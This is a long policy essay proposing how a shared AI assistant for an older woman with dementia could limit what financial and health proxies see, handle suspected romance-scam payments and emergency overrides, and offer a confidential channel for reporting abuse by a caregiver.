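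OpenAI's rules for teenagers are more specific. According to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, its models should put protection ahead of autonomy when there are safety risks, and avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behavior from caregivers. This is sensible for a boy who wants to conceal his drug use, but how a model should treat a girl who wants to call a helpline without her father finding out is less clear. OpenAI presumably doesn't regard asking for help as risky behavior, but a cautious model might respond mainly to the secrecy. Extending the rule to adults with dementia without an exception for abuse could leave Ruth worse off than no rule would.

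Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, from users. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against users' basic interests. By default, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and refuse to deceive users in ways that harm them or to take part in clearly illegal actions against them, such as unauthorized data collection.

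These rules would give Ruth some protection if a company sold her son a monitoring product built on Claude. Claude should not tell her a conversation is private if it knows her son will receive a copy. The ban on illegal data collection would help her less, because a guardian's access may be lawful and the model usually cannot check a court order.

The constitution also recognizes that several users may share a conversation and have authority over different matters, as colleagues on a project do. An operator could therefore tell Claude that Ruth's son makes decisions about her money and her niece about her treatment. The operator would still have to specify separately what Claude may tell each of them.

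## Which conversations and data should a financial or health proxy be unable to see?

A company that wanted to build a shared assistant for Ruth's family would need a rule for what her son and her niece may each learn from it. No law or accepted standard provides one. The four questions below are a proposal, based on the purpose limit in guardianship law, the abuse exception in HIPAA and the preferences that older people described to researchers. The company would ask them about each kind of data and each proxy:

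1. Does the proxy's duty require this item?
2. Would less detail serve the duty just as well?
3. Is the item about the proxy?
4. Has the protected person objected to sharing it?

A proxy sees only the items that their duty requires or that Ruth chooses to share. For items the duty requires, the proxy gets the least detailed version they can act on, which may be an alert when a particular event happens, a regular summary, or the full record.

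A proxy should not see Ruth's complaints about them or signs that she is afraid of them, even if these bear on the proxy's duty. This limit applies to every proxy, whether or not anyone suspects them, but it should not cover plain facts the proxy already knows. If Ruth's son is her proxy and she gives him $200, hiding the payment from him is pointless, but he should not see what she told the assistant about it.

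If Ruth objects to her son seeing an item, the assistant should show him one level less detail, such as a summary instead of the full view or an alert instead of a summary. Her objection should not always remove his access entirely, because he cannot pay a bill he doesn't know exists. If he doesn't need the item to carry out his duty, Ruth can refuse without giving a reason, and the assistant should not tell him that she refused.

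### Applying the test

The table assumes that each proxy has ordinary authority over their whole field, that Ruth has given no instructions of her own, and that there is no emergency.

| Item | Financial proxy | Health proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Full view | None |
| Bills | Full view, but only a summary of medical bills | Alert only |
| Medication | None | Full view |
| Appointments | None | Full view, medical only |
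| Symptoms | None | Summary |
| Transcripts | None | None |
| Voice recordings | None | None |
| Saved memories | None | None |
| Location | None | Alert only |
| Messages to friends or a lawyer | None | None |
| Talk of sex and relationships | None | None |
| Complaints about care | None | Summary |

A guardian with authority over both money and health would get the broader access listed in each row, but still couldn't see transcripts, recordings, saved memories, private messages or conversations about sex and relationships.

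Several entries are open to dispute. Ruth's son should see all her transactions, though one could argue that he needs only the bills and an alert about anything unusual. Theft and duplicate charges often show up only in the individual lines, and a conservator usually has to account to a court for the money. Someone who manages only one source of income, such as a representative payee, should see only the account that receives it. For a medical bill, the son needs only the amount, the due date and the name of the hospital, because the line items can reveal a diagnosis. Ruth's niece needs an alert if an unpaid bill or a high price threatens a treatment. She would also learn from it why Ruth was skipping her tablets.

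Guardians would probably object most to losing the transcripts, since the law requires them to find out what the adult prefers. An assistant could help Ruth write a statement of her preferences while she is able, covering where she wants to live, whom she wants to see and which treatments she dreads. Both proxies could read it. It would tell a guardian more about her wishes than a year of small talk, though someone would have to review it with her because it would go out of date.

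Recordings could contain medical clues, such as slurred speech after a stroke. The assistant can check for these as Ruth speaks without keeping the audio. Viranda and colleagues built ARC to process speech in memory and store only transcripts and summaries. Without the audio, though, Ruth might lose her best evidence if somebody shouted at her in the kitchen.

A summary of Ruth's symptoms may be more useful than the conversations. The niece could learn that Ruth felt dizzy on four of the past seven mornings, each time after taking the new pill. Chest pain should trigger an immediate alert. A summary omits Ruth's own description of a pain, which can matter to a doctor, so the assistant could offer to send her exact words to the clinic.

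A location alert could notify the niece if Ruth has not come home by her usual time. It should not show where she has been, since that might be a lawyer's office. Neither proxy should be able to set the alert's boundaries alone, because a controlling relative could draw them around the house.

Access to conversations about sex and relationships is harder to decide, especially for adults with intellectual disabilities, who face a substantial risk of sexual abuse. A guardian may fear that a man the adult calls her boyfriend is exploiting her. But if the guardian can read everything she says about him, the adult may stop asking about contraception or what to do when she doesn't want to be touched. The health proxy can learn about an infection from the medical record instead. The assistant should treat signs of force, fear or confusion about consent as possible abuse, which calls for a separate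 response.

A health proxy also needs to know whether care workers are treating Ruth properly. The assistant should ask Ruth before it passes on a complaint, since an aide who hears about it might punish her. It should hide a complaint about the son or the niece from both of them, because even a kind niece may repeat it to the son.

### The case for role-based controls

The closest published proposal concerns patient portals. In *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults*, Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues (2022) object to hospitals setting one level of access for everyone and call for detailed controls based on each caregiver's role. One patient might want a relative to request prescription refills and write to the doctor without reading the clinical notes. Another might want the relative to read the notes because memory problems make her forget what the doctor told her. Wolff and colleagues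 want the federal government to make such controls a condition of certifying health-record software. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no trial of the controls.

A system can apply roles only if it has a record of who holds them. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* reports that portals typically do not record who helps a patient or what each person does. Ruth's family would have to enter this information, and her son might overstate his own role.

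*Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations*, a review of the research, found that caregivers use the patient's own login more often than the separate login that a role would attach to. *Care Partners of Persons With Dementia Use of Shared Access* (Gleason, 2023) examined five years of records for 49,382 patients aged 65 and over at one health system. Only 10.4% of those with diagnosed dementia had anyone using a proxy login, compared with 3.3% of the others. The table would protect few people if families continued to share passwords, so a limited account should be easier to set up in the assistant than a shared account.

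Clinicians worry instead that hidden information leads to bad care. In *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records*, Tierney, Alpert and colleagues (2015) let 105 patients at a primary care clinic restrict what its staff saw. Staff could override a restriction by clicking a "break the glass" button. Over six months, staff did so for 6 (14%) of the 43 returning patients who had hidden something. Yet 71% of the staff surveyed thought that such restrictions would harm the quality of care, though 54% agreed that patients should have control.

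Tierney himself opposed letting patients hide information from their doctors. In a statement quoted by Radiology Business, he acknowledged that patients might trust him less if he told them he intended to override their choices at every visit, but he considered his duty to them more important. Earlier studies suggest that health professionals have mixed or worried views of such detailed control, according to *Behavioral Health Professionals’ Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 1)* (Ivanova, Tang and colleagues, 2022). These objections apply strongly to a doctor, somewhat to a niece who has to consent to treatment, and hardly at all to a son who pays the gas bill.

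Ruth would also have to manage the settings. Patients generally like detailed control, but *Behavioral Health Professionals' Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)* points out that few studies have tested it with their real records. Viranda and colleagues recommend that a system enforce a user's choices across conversations without making the user review every disclosure. For someone with moderate dementia, the default settings will matter more than the range of options.

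US regulators have not adopted the plan Wolff and colleagues suggested. In 2023, the federal office that certifies health-record software considered several rules on patient-requested restrictions but finalized only one, according to AHIMA (2023), an association of health information professionals. Certified portals must give patients an online way to request a restriction (Ropes & Gray, *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI*, 2023), but the hospital still decides whether to grant it.

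The office has since proposed to require less. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) announced a proposed rule, published on December 29, 2025, which the office says would reduce the burden on developers. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the certification requirements the rule would remove, including those for security tags, access control, audit reports and emergency access. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* counts 34 of 60 requirements to be removed and notes that the rule was not yet final. Vendors could keep these features voluntarily. Certification would not normally cover Ruth's assistant, but if hospital software drops these features, the assistant's developers will have fewer tested models to copy.

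### When permitted data reveals what is hidden

Limits on access can fail even when every proxy uses the right account. In the clinic that Tierney and colleagues studied, the software hid restricted diagnoses and test results but not free-text reports. If a patient hid a diagnosis of depression from the problem list, a doctor could still read about it in a specialist's letter. An assistant creates more ways for hidden information to leak because it constantly produces new text from old data.

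Suppose Ruth consults a lawyer about removing her son as her agent. He is allowed to see her transactions, so he would find a $350 payment to a family law firm. The assistant could label the payment "professional services" and leave out the name. If it did this only for lawyers, her son could tell from the label that she had paid one, so it would have to cover dentists, accountants and others too. The name of a fraudster posing as a financial adviser would then also be hidden, so someone other than the son, such as the bank or a court, would need to be able to check it.

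The son may also be able to read the name on the bank's website. A small separate account that he does not manage would work better. Nobody would be watching the money in it, so Ruth or a court could limit the balance to an amount she could afford to lose.

A prescription can reveal a relationship in the same way. If Ruth's niece sees an antibiotic commonly used for a sexually transmitted infection, she can look it up and guess both the infection and the relationship. Hiding the drug would be dangerous, because the niece might need to tell an emergency doctor what Ruth is taking. The assistant could instead show the name, dose and warnings without the diagnosis, and remove the drug from the niece's list when the course ends. This protects Ruth only partly, since some drugs have one obvious use. It also means the niece could not find an old prescription on the list if a doctor later asked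 about it.

A complaint is most likely to reach a proxy through a summary. After each session, ARC summarized the content, emotional tone and any safety concerns, and it used these summaries in later sessions. If Ruth's assistant had a similar feature, an angry conversation about her son could appear in her niece's weekly digest as a note that Ruth had been anxious about her family.

One remedy is to attach a list of permitted readers to every record, and to let people read a summary only if they may read everything behind it. Suppose the digest draws on a note about dizziness, which Ruth and her niece may read, and a conversation about her son, which only Ruth may read:

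{Ruth, niece} ∩ {Ruth} = {Ruth}

The niece gets no digest, which protects Ruth's privacy but doesn't help the niece. It would be better to write her digest using only the records she may read, because models told to keep a secret sometimes leak it. Separate digests take more work to produce, and each would lack some context. For example, the assistant might tell the niece that Ruth had missed her tablets but not that they cost too much, because Ruth mentioned the cost while complaining about her son. To prevent this, the assistant could ask Ruth whether it may tell her niece about the cost without mentioning her son.

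### Ruth's online acquaintance

Suppose Ruth has met a man called Martin online and is sending him money. She tells the assistant that she loves him and that her son must not find out. She has about $400 left each month after her regular bills, but this month she has sent Martin $1,900.

Ruth's son has a duty to know about the payments, because they threaten money she needs for bills, but that duty does not require him to know about Martin. The payments are not about the son, so he has no conflict of interest that would justify hiding them. Because Ruth has objected, he would see a summary of these transactions instead of the individual lines, and it would show that $1,900 had gone to a private individual. He might still find Martin's name in the bank's records, and the assistant should not promise Ruth otherwise.

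The assistant should first talk to Ruth alone. It could ask whether she has met Martin in person and what he says the money is for, and explain how romance scams work. If the payments continue, it should tell her that it will alert her son about the money and nothing else. She could then choose to tell him herself. Warning her is risky because Martin may persuade her to send more before anyone can act.

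The alert could read:

> Payments from Ruth's account to one new recipient reached $1,900 this month. She usually has about $400 left after bills. The payments may be a gift or fraud. Could you please check that her bills are covered and ask the bank to review the payments?

Everything in it comes from the account records. It leaves out Martin's name, Ruth's feelings, her request for secrecy and the fact that she discussed any of this with the assistant. Her son may still question her about it, and she may feel betrayed. But he can protect the money for her bills without reading her love letters, and she has less reason to stop talking to the assistant.

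The alert would come too late if Ruth said tonight that she planned to send her savings in the morning. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI for older adults with cognitive impairment, describes building human control into critical moments of use. A large payment is one such moment, and Ruth could arrange in advance for the bank to delay any transfer above $500 and call her about it. The delay would apply to every recipient, so it would reveal nothing about Martin. It would also hold up a legitimate payment to a roofer.

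The answer would change if Ruth sent Martin $40 a month, because she could afford it and her son would have no need to know. If she said she was hiding the payments because her son had taken her bank card, the assistant should not alert him, because her explanation involves him. The concern about Martin should go to the bank or someone else she trusts. If Ruth understood the risk and still wanted to give Martin the money, the alert would help her son plan for her bills but would not give him authority to stop her.

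### An emergency override

Sometimes a proxy will need more than the table allows. Suppose Ruth has not come home by ten at night, and her niece wants to know what Ruth last told the assistant. Latulipe and colleagues suggested an emergency override for patient portals, but the best-documented example is for clinicians using My Health Record, Australia's national system of online health summaries, where patients can restrict access with a code.

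According to the privacy regulator's guidance (OAIC, 2024), a clinician may override the code to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety if asking the patient for consent would be unreasonable or impracticable. Inconvenience alone is not enough. A separate rule covers threats to public health. The override lasts five days, and the clinician must record why it was necessary. It does not give access to deleted information, hidden documents or the patient's personal notes. Clinicians may not use it to look at a relative's record.

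That last restriction matters for Ruth because the people asking to override her privacy will usually be relatives, who would lack a clinician's training and could have a personal interest in what they found. Someone outside the family should therefore approve any such request before access begins.

Experience in Australia also suggests that checking afterward is not enough. For *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, the regulator OAIC surveyed 150 family doctors' clinics and 150 pharmacies whose staff had used the override in 2022, according to the system's logs. Yet 65% of respondents said that nobody there had used it that year. Only 28% kept a record of each use, and less than 13% reviewed the logs. More than 63% gave no reason that matched the emergency test, but this is not a rate of misuse, because many of them did not know that anyone had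 used the override, and some others had used it with the patient's consent, which may be lawful.

The proposal below borrows from the Australian system and makes it stricter where a relative would be the one asking.

| Element | My Health Record | Proposal for a shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious threat, and no practical way to get consent | The same, plus a reason to think the assistant holds useful information |
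| Approver | The clinician who needs access | A trained person outside the family |
| Duration | Five days | 24 hours, or less if the emergency ends sooner |
| Record | Automatic log and the clinician's written reasons | The same, in a log that no proxy can edit |
| Notice | Automatic to the system's operator, optional for the patient | Ruth and a second person she has chosen, within a day |
| Never opened | Deleted information, hidden documents, personal notes | Messages to a lawyer, complaints about the person asking, reports of abuse |

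The approver could work for the assistant's provider or for a crisis service. Staffing this role at night would cost money. Even a short wait for approval could be dangerous, so the niece should call the emergency services first if Ruth's life may be at risk. The approver should open only what the emergency requires. If Ruth is missing, that might be her current location and her last few hours of conversation.

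Rules in two US states informed the limits on time and notice. In Rhode Island, emergency access may not outlast the emergency, according to RIQI's *Temporary Emergency Access*. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024) explains that in New York the organization must notify the patient within ten days and say how to request a log of who opened the record. Ten days is too long for Ruth, who may no longer remember the night in question. The second person matters for the same reason, and should not be the proxy who asked. Australia's 2026 rules now set periods for keeping access records, according to Healthy North Coast's *GP MHR actions* (2026), but records do little good if nobody reads them, so the second person should also read the log.

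Ruth should also be able to track ordinary access. My Health Record users can choose to receive a notice whenever a representative opens their record, according to Carers Queensland's *My Health Record*. Latulipe and colleagues cite research in which patients wanted to know who had looked at their records and when.

The son should not have an override for money, because a bank can freeze a suspicious payment without anyone reading Ruth's conversations. If her niece needs the override every week, her normal access is probably too narrow. People can also start using an override out of habit. Of the 102 overrides that Tierney and colleagues recorded, 92 concerned patients outside the study, who presumably had nothing hidden. The AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* warns that requiring the extra step too widely wastes clinicians' time.

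### Changing access as capacity changes

The right level of access will change over time. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Chang and others in which older adults expected an assistant to support their autonomy early in cognitive decline and to side more with a caregiver later. This is a plausible account of what people expect, but it is too blunt as a design if the assistant changes sides on every subject at once. Ruth may need her niece to take over her medication years before she stops caring who reads her messages.

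Access should therefore change one row at a time, based on evidence about that task. If Ruth can no longer describe her symptoms consistently, her niece could see the full symptom notes instead of a summary. If Ruth has got lost twice, her niece might see her location whenever she is out alone. Neither change justifies reading the transcripts. Ruth's messages to a lawyer and her complaints about her relatives should stay hidden from her niece however far the dementia progresses.

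Someone other than the proxy who would gain access should decide whether Ruth needs the change. This could be her doctor, or a court if she has a guardian. Each increase in access should expire after a set period, perhaps three months, unless someone renews it. An infection can leave an older person badly confused for a few weeks, and Ruth's niece might otherwise keep the extra access long after Ruth had recovered. Confusion that comes only in the evening should not change access. The assistant can save questions that are not urgent for the morning.

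These reviews also guard against help that turns into control. *Experiences of Older Mental Health Patients and Their Care Partners*, an interview study of shared access to clinical notes, warns that relatives may use the notes to control a patient, even though every patient in the study had agreed to share them. It adds that some control may be appropriate in dementia. A proxy may not notice when support has become control, which is another reason to involve someone else in the review.

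For many adults with intellectual disabilities, a proxy's access should shrink over time. A 22-year-old who learns to manage his own tablets might first replace his mother's full view with a summary, then with an alert if he misses two doses. Without a scheduled review, she could still be checking every dose when he is 40.

Ruth's earlier instructions may conflict with what she says now. If she once asked for privacy and now agrees to share, the assistant should check that she understands what her relatives would see. If she cannot understand this, the earlier instruction should stand. If she once agreed to share and now refuses, the sharing should stop unless her refusal would expose her to serious harm. Both rules favor privacy because nobody can undo a disclosure.

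An instruction written for this situation deserves more weight. Suppose at 74, before her diagnosis, Ruth wrote, "If I ever start sending money to strangers, tell my son, even if I beg you not to." Four years later, she begs the assistant not to tell him about Martin. She foresaw both the payments and the plea, so the assistant should alert her son to the payments. It should still leave out her conversations, which she never agreed to share.

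The instruction Ruth gave at 74 only has the assistant tell her son that her money is at risk. One could object that Ruth, who loves Martin now, should not have to obey a past self she barely remembers. That objection would be stronger if the instruction cut her off from Martin or let her son read her messages. The instruction would lose its force if Ruth now refused because her son had started to threaten her, since she was planning for a stranger who might take her money and assumed her son would help.

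## How could a person report abuse without the caregiver finding out?

Hiding Ruth's complaints from her son does not bring her any help. To get help, she has to reach another person through a device he may control, without him finding out. OpenAI's alerts, the nearest existing feature, go to a parent or a chosen contact and cover crises such as suicide rather than abuse. The design below is therefore a proposal, which draws on how phone companies, support websites and nursing homes have each dealt with part of the problem.

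### What a confidential channel has to withstand

The reporting channel has to stay safe even if the caregiver lives in the same house, set up the devices and has tried the channel to see how it works.

| What the caregiver does | What the design needs |
|---|---|
| Signs in with the person's password | Nothing left on the account that anyone could reopen |
| Reads the history | No entry, and no blank line where an entry would be |
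| Receives alerts | No alert to any proxy about what happens in the channel |
| Overhears speech | A neutral opening, quiet replies and an instant way to change the subject |
| Notices a gap | Ordinary records that are incomplete for everyone |
| Pressures the person to reveal what they said | No transcript to hand over, and one standard answer to every question about the channel |

The password is the hardest of these problems. The system can't tell Ruth from a son who has signed in as her, so it would show him anything it would later show her. Ruth can speak through the channel, but once the conversation ends, nobody must be able to open it from her account, including Ruth. This is a loss for her, because a person with dementia has more reason than most to want a record of what she said. Any lasting record has to stay with the person who took her report.

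A missing record can also give her away. Suppose her son sees her talking to her phone at ten in the morning and finds no conversation from that morning in the history. If the assistant saved everything else, he would know that she had used the channel. If it routinely left out ordinary conversations too, he could conclude very little. As an illustration, suppose Ruth uses the channel on 1 day in 100, and the history has a gap for some other reason on 30% of the remaining days. When her son finds a gap, the chance that the channel caused it is:

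0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 0.03

The assistant could leave harmless gaps in the record by never saving small talk about the weather or the time. It could hide more by filling the gap with an invented conversation, but a doctor or court might later rely on the false record.

### Hotline calls and phone bills

The closest legal precedent concerns phone records. An abuser who shares a phone plan with someone may be able to look up every number that person calls. According to The Regulatory Review's *FCC’s New Rule Protects Domestic Violence Survivors’ Cell Phone Access* (2024), an advocate at a shelter in Kansas City said some survivors save a hotline's number under "Pizza" or "Chinese food". This disguises the contact on the phone, but the number still appears in the account's call log.

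Congress passed the Safe Connections Act in 2022 to help survivors of domestic violence and related crimes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then wrote *Protection of the privacy of calls and text messages to covered hotlines*, a rule that requires US phone companies to leave calls and texts to listed hotlines out of any log that customers can see. The companies take the list from a central database and have 15 days to apply each update. The FCC's *Definitions* count a call even if it never connects, so someone who hangs up before anyone answers should get the same protection. The companies must still keep internal records of these calls, which The Regulatory Review explains are for possible criminal or civil investigations.

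An assistant could copy most of this approach. The company removes the entry for everyone who contacts a listed number, so customers don't have to ask for the protection, prove that they need it or change a setting. Evidence also survives where the abuser can't reach it.

The rule covers only what the phone company shows its customers, so Ruth's handset could still list the call. The database is for domestic violence hotlines, so it might not include the number of an adult protective services office.

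The rule may not be in force yet. Telecommunications Law Professionals' *WCB Releases Download Data File Specifications for the Domestic Violence Hotline Database* (2024) gives a deadline of August 20, 2025 for larger companies. Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer got at least 14 months from December 2024, so their deadline is February 2026 at the earliest. But the FCC also promised companies at least two months after it released a test version of the database, and it is unclear whether it has released one. Until a phone company confirms that it hides these calls, an assistant should not tell Ruth that a hotline call will stay off the bill.

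No published figures seem to show whether hiding calls leads more people to make them. The figures are discouraging for another part of the Act, which helps survivors in financial hardship pay for phone service for up to six months after they ask to leave an abuser's plan. The FCC's *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Emergency Lifeline Support For Survivors Report* (2025) counts 5,429 applications between September 2024 and December 2025, of which 2,469 qualified under the ordinary rules for people on low incomes. Because the vast majority of applicants had not submitted documents about leaving the plan, only 17 of the other 2,960 qualified as survivors, and two people enrolled.

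Low awareness probably played a part too. In a survey for the same report, 62% of respondents suggested that survivors had heard of the ordinary program but not of the new benefit, and only 31% had told survivors about the benefit themselves. The survey went to survivor organizations, phone companies and tribal organizations, and about 3.4% of recipients replied, so the percentages are rough. All this suggests that a confidential channel will help few people if they have to supply paperwork or have never heard of it, but it isn't evidence about the call-log rule.

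### Exit buttons and private telephones

Many websites for abuse survivors have a quick-exit button, which replaces the page with something harmless such as a search engine. Building services around the needs of people who have lived through such harm is usually called *trauma-informed design*. *Trauma-Informed Design* (2023), by the UK Ministry of Justice's digital team (MoJ Digital), describes how the team developed one such button. In March 2020, a team member noticed that people seeking legal aid over domestic abuse could be at risk while using the service. The team developed "Exit this page" with help from a specialist who worked with survivors.

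Exit buttons often have design flaws. *Click Here to Exit* (2023) examined exit mechanisms on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites. Cookie notices sometimes covered the button, and on some sites it disappeared when the user scrolled down. Some buttons removed the page from the browser's history, but many only changed what was on the screen.

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), a US advocacy organization, warns in *Exit From This Website Quickly* that an exit button helps only against someone who looks over the user's shoulder or walks into the room, not against someone who checks the history later or monitors the device. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) adds that clearing the whole history could make someone more suspicious, and advises people to remove only the pages they want to keep private. Ruth would find this difficult, so the assistant would have to do the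 equivalent for her.

Advocates consider a separate device safer, and the Virginia Sexual and Domestic Violence Action Alliance's *Tech Safety and Privacy* recommends one that the other person has never accessed. A second phone may be realistic for a younger survivor, but Ruth would have to hide it, charge it and remember where it was. Getting one may also become harder. Android Authority's *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* (2026) describes a proposal that could require phone companies to collect much more information from customers before activating service. An NNEDV specialist told the FCC that some behavior it seems to treat as suspicious, such as changing numbers or using a PO box, is standard safety practice for survivors. For Ruth, a phone at her clinic or her sister's house would probably work better than one she had to hide.

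Federal rules for nursing homes offer an older precedent. Homes that take Medicare or Medicaid must give residents reasonable access to a telephone and a place to use it where nobody can overhear them. Residents may also keep a cell phone at their own expense. The homes must display contact details for the agencies and advocates that take complaints, so residents can find out whom to call without asking the staff.

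These rules keep what a resident says private, but not the fact that she made a call. A resident who needs an aide to dial or to push her wheelchair to the telephone still depends on that aide. The rules also don't apply in Ruth's kitchen, where no inspector will check whether she has a private place to talk.

### How Ruth would use the channel

Suppose Ruth's son has her password. He has taken her bank card, and he shouts at her when she asks for it back. He has never objected to the assistant, because he can read everything she says to it.

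Ruth first has to know that help exists. The assistant could tell every user during setup and about once a month afterward, always in the same words: "If anyone hurts you, frightens you or takes your things, tell me. I can connect you with someone who can help." It would say this even with a relative in the room. Ruth's son would hear the message too, but it would not single him out, because every household would hear it. He might still forbid her to ask the assistant for help, and she may forget the message within the hour.

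A person should be able to open the channel in ordinary language, without a code word. Ruth would forget a code word, and one that the company had taught to millions of users would not be secret. Suppose that after her son leaves for work, she tells the assistant, "He's got my card again and he shouted at me." The assistant has to recognize this as a possible report before it saves anything, or her son could find the message in the history. The system would therefore have to hold every message in temporary memory and check it before writing it to the history.

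This check will sometimes fail. If Ruth repeats her son's explanation that he is "looking after" her card, the assistant may treat the remark as small talk and save it. So the app should also have a help button with a picture on it. The button could lead to a list of problems, including falls, gas leaks, scams and feeling unsafe, so that anyone who saw her open it would learn little.

Before going any further, the assistant should ask a question that would sound harmless to anyone listening, such as "Would you like to talk about that now?" If she had spoken to the kitchen speaker, it should suggest that she pick up her phone, without giving the reason aloud. She also needs a spoken version of the exit button. If she asks about the weather, the assistant should close the channel at once and give her the forecast. Her son could still come back for his keys and hear her from the hall before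 she had time to change the subject. A camera he had installed in the kitchen would also let him hear her.

The assistant then offers to connect Ruth to a trained person. Who that person should be and what they must pass on are separate questions. The provider should place the call over its own internet connection instead of from Ruth's number, and keep it out of the phone's list of recent calls. While she waits, the assistant could remind her every half-minute why she is holding the phone. She may still hang up if nobody answers quickly. She may also refuse the offer, perhaps because she thinks a stranger who hears about her son will put her in a home.

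Suppose a woman answers after two minutes and asks whether Ruth is alone, what has happened and whether there is a safe way to reach her again. Unless Ruth names one, the service should not call, text or write to her, because her son could see or hear the message first. Ruth says that she sees a nurse on Thursday and that her son usually waits in the car. If Ruth agrees, the woman can arrange for someone to speak to her at the clinic. This plan fails if the clinic moves the appointment or her son comes in.

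Ruth's son checks the account that evening and finds only a question about trash collection from that morning. He asks the assistant whether his mother has been talking about him, and it gives its standard answer that it does not keep or discuss conversations about private help. Ruth would get the same answer if she asked on that login whether she had reported him, which may upset her. The assistant could offer to reconnect her with the service, where a person could confirm her identity before discussing the report.

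At supper, Ruth tells him that a nice woman is going to get her card back.

### What to keep out of the account

Designers can control most traces of a conversation, though not Ruth's remark at supper. These traces can appear well outside the chat history.

| Possible trace | Rule for the channel |
|---|---|
| History | No entry, and no copy of the sentence that opened the channel |
| Saved memories | Nothing saved, so later answers cannot draw on the conversation |
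| Summaries | The system writes them without access to the conversation |
| Notifications | None on any linked device, including notices of missed calls |
| Usage and billing | No charge, minutes or call entry |
| Advertising | No use of the conversation to choose ads |
| Data export | No copy in any file that someone signed in to the account can download |

A personalized ad for a family lawyer could expose Ruth even if no transcript remained on the screen. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a comparison of five chatbot services, law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Personalization is on by default and can draw on past chats and stored memories.

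If nothing is saved in memory, the assistant might later send Ruth to her son for help. To prevent this without leaving a note he could find, the assistant could ask every user whom they want to contact and never suggest a relative by name.

Alerts need a similar rule. If Ruth mentions suicide while using the channel, the usual system might notify a trusted contact, who could be her son. The person taking her report should decide what to do instead.

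The provider also has to decide whether to keep a copy of the report. The call-log rule favors keeping an internal record, since a survivor may need evidence. But if the provider stores a recording of Ruth's report, her son could request it as her agent or conservator, and staff who receive a valid-looking power of attorney might release it by mistake. It seems better for the provider to keep only the time of the call and the name of the service that answered it, in a system separate from her account. The service would keep the details of the report, ideally under professional confidentiality rules. Ruth would have less evidence if the service lost its notes.

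### Why every user should have it

If the assistant offered a confidential channel only to people at risk, Ruth's son would know from seeing it on her account that someone suspected him. If she had to turn it on, he could find the setting. A channel that is always on for everyone avoids both problems. It also protects people whom no professional has identified as at risk. They are probably the majority of victims, because so few cases reach the authorities.

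No proxy should be able to switch off the reporting channel, because an abusive proxy has the most reason to do so. The channel should keep working during quiet hours, when voice is disabled, and when someone has blocked other features. A proxy could still cancel the subscription, though this would accomplish less if the channel works without one. Software can't stop a proxy from unplugging the speaker or taking the phone.

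A guardian with good intentions might object to a feature he can't control. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability uses the channel ten times a day to complain that her brother chose the wrong television program. Her calls occupy trained staff, and her guardian may worry that one will lead to an investigation. The service can recognize her as a frequent caller and agree with her on regular times to talk. If that fails, the guardian can ask a court for a restriction. Under the uniform guardianship act, he already needs a court order or a specific good reason to limit an adult's contact with other people, so it would be odd to let him block the channel in the assistant's settings without either.

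Another objection is that secrecy can also protect someone who is exploiting the person. Martin, the online acquaintance who was taking Ruth's money, would benefit if she could talk to him where her son couldn't see. The channel should therefore connect only to a fixed list of services that the provider has checked. Nobody should be able to add a contact, send money through it or use it as a private inbox.

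### Users who forget, cannot read or tell the caregiver

A reporting channel that works for most adults could still fail those who need it most, such as people with dementia or an intellectual disability. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a channel with these users, so the suggestions here need testing with them, preferably without their caregivers in the room.

Ruth may forget that she has reported her son and report him again, perhaps with different details. The service should link the calls and expect some inconsistency. She may also deny everything when someone visits on Thursday, because she has forgotten, because she is frightened, or because nothing happened. The assistant can't tell which, and it should not keep a private note to remind her.

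For people who can't read, every step has to work through speech or pictures, including the explanation of what the channel can't guarantee. Some adults with intellectual disabilities communicate by choosing symbols on a tablet, and a relative or care worker often decides which symbols are included. Without symbols for "hit", "touch", "money" or "afraid", the person can't report much. These symbols should be on the device from the beginning, and a caregiver should not be able to remove them. The person must also be able to open the app unaided, since someone who always needs help to open it can't use it to report the helper.

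The person may tell the caregiver about the report out of habit, honesty or confusion. An adult whose mother always asks about their day may mention it when she asks. The service should assume that the caregiver will find out soon, rather than rely on a promise of secrecy, which the person may forget and which could make them feel they have done something wrong. While Ruth is still on the line, the woman could ask her what her son would do if he knew, and arrange help sooner if the answer is worrying.

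The service's description of itself also matters because Ruth may repeat it to her caregiver. Saying at supper that she had "a chat about how I'm getting on" will cause less trouble than saying "I reported you". But the description must be honest, and Ruth has to understand that the person she is speaking to may act on what she says. Otherwise she has not really agreed to the conversation.

### Advocates' warnings about AI

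People who work with survivors would probably distrust much of this. NNEDV's *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide for advocates, warns them never to use an unspecialized chatbot in place of a human advocate. A chatbot's false reassurance may delay a survivor in seeking help, and its advice can be dangerous yet sound completely confident. The guide also calls it dangerous and unethical to let AI assess a survivor's risk or decide how urgently they need help.

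This is the main reason for the assistant to connect Ruth with a person as quickly as possible. It should not question her about the abuse, judge whether her account is plausible or write her a safety plan. It does need to recognize when a remark may be a report, which is a kind of automated judgment. The risk is tolerable if the only result is an offer to connect her and she can get the same offer by pressing the help button.

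The service should also hear from Ruth herself instead of receiving a report the assistant wrote. NNEDV points out that AI note-takers can produce completely inaccurate text, which is hard to correct once it enters a record. A summary that changed "he shouted at me" to "he hit me" could start the wrong investigation and make Ruth look unreliable when she contradicted it.

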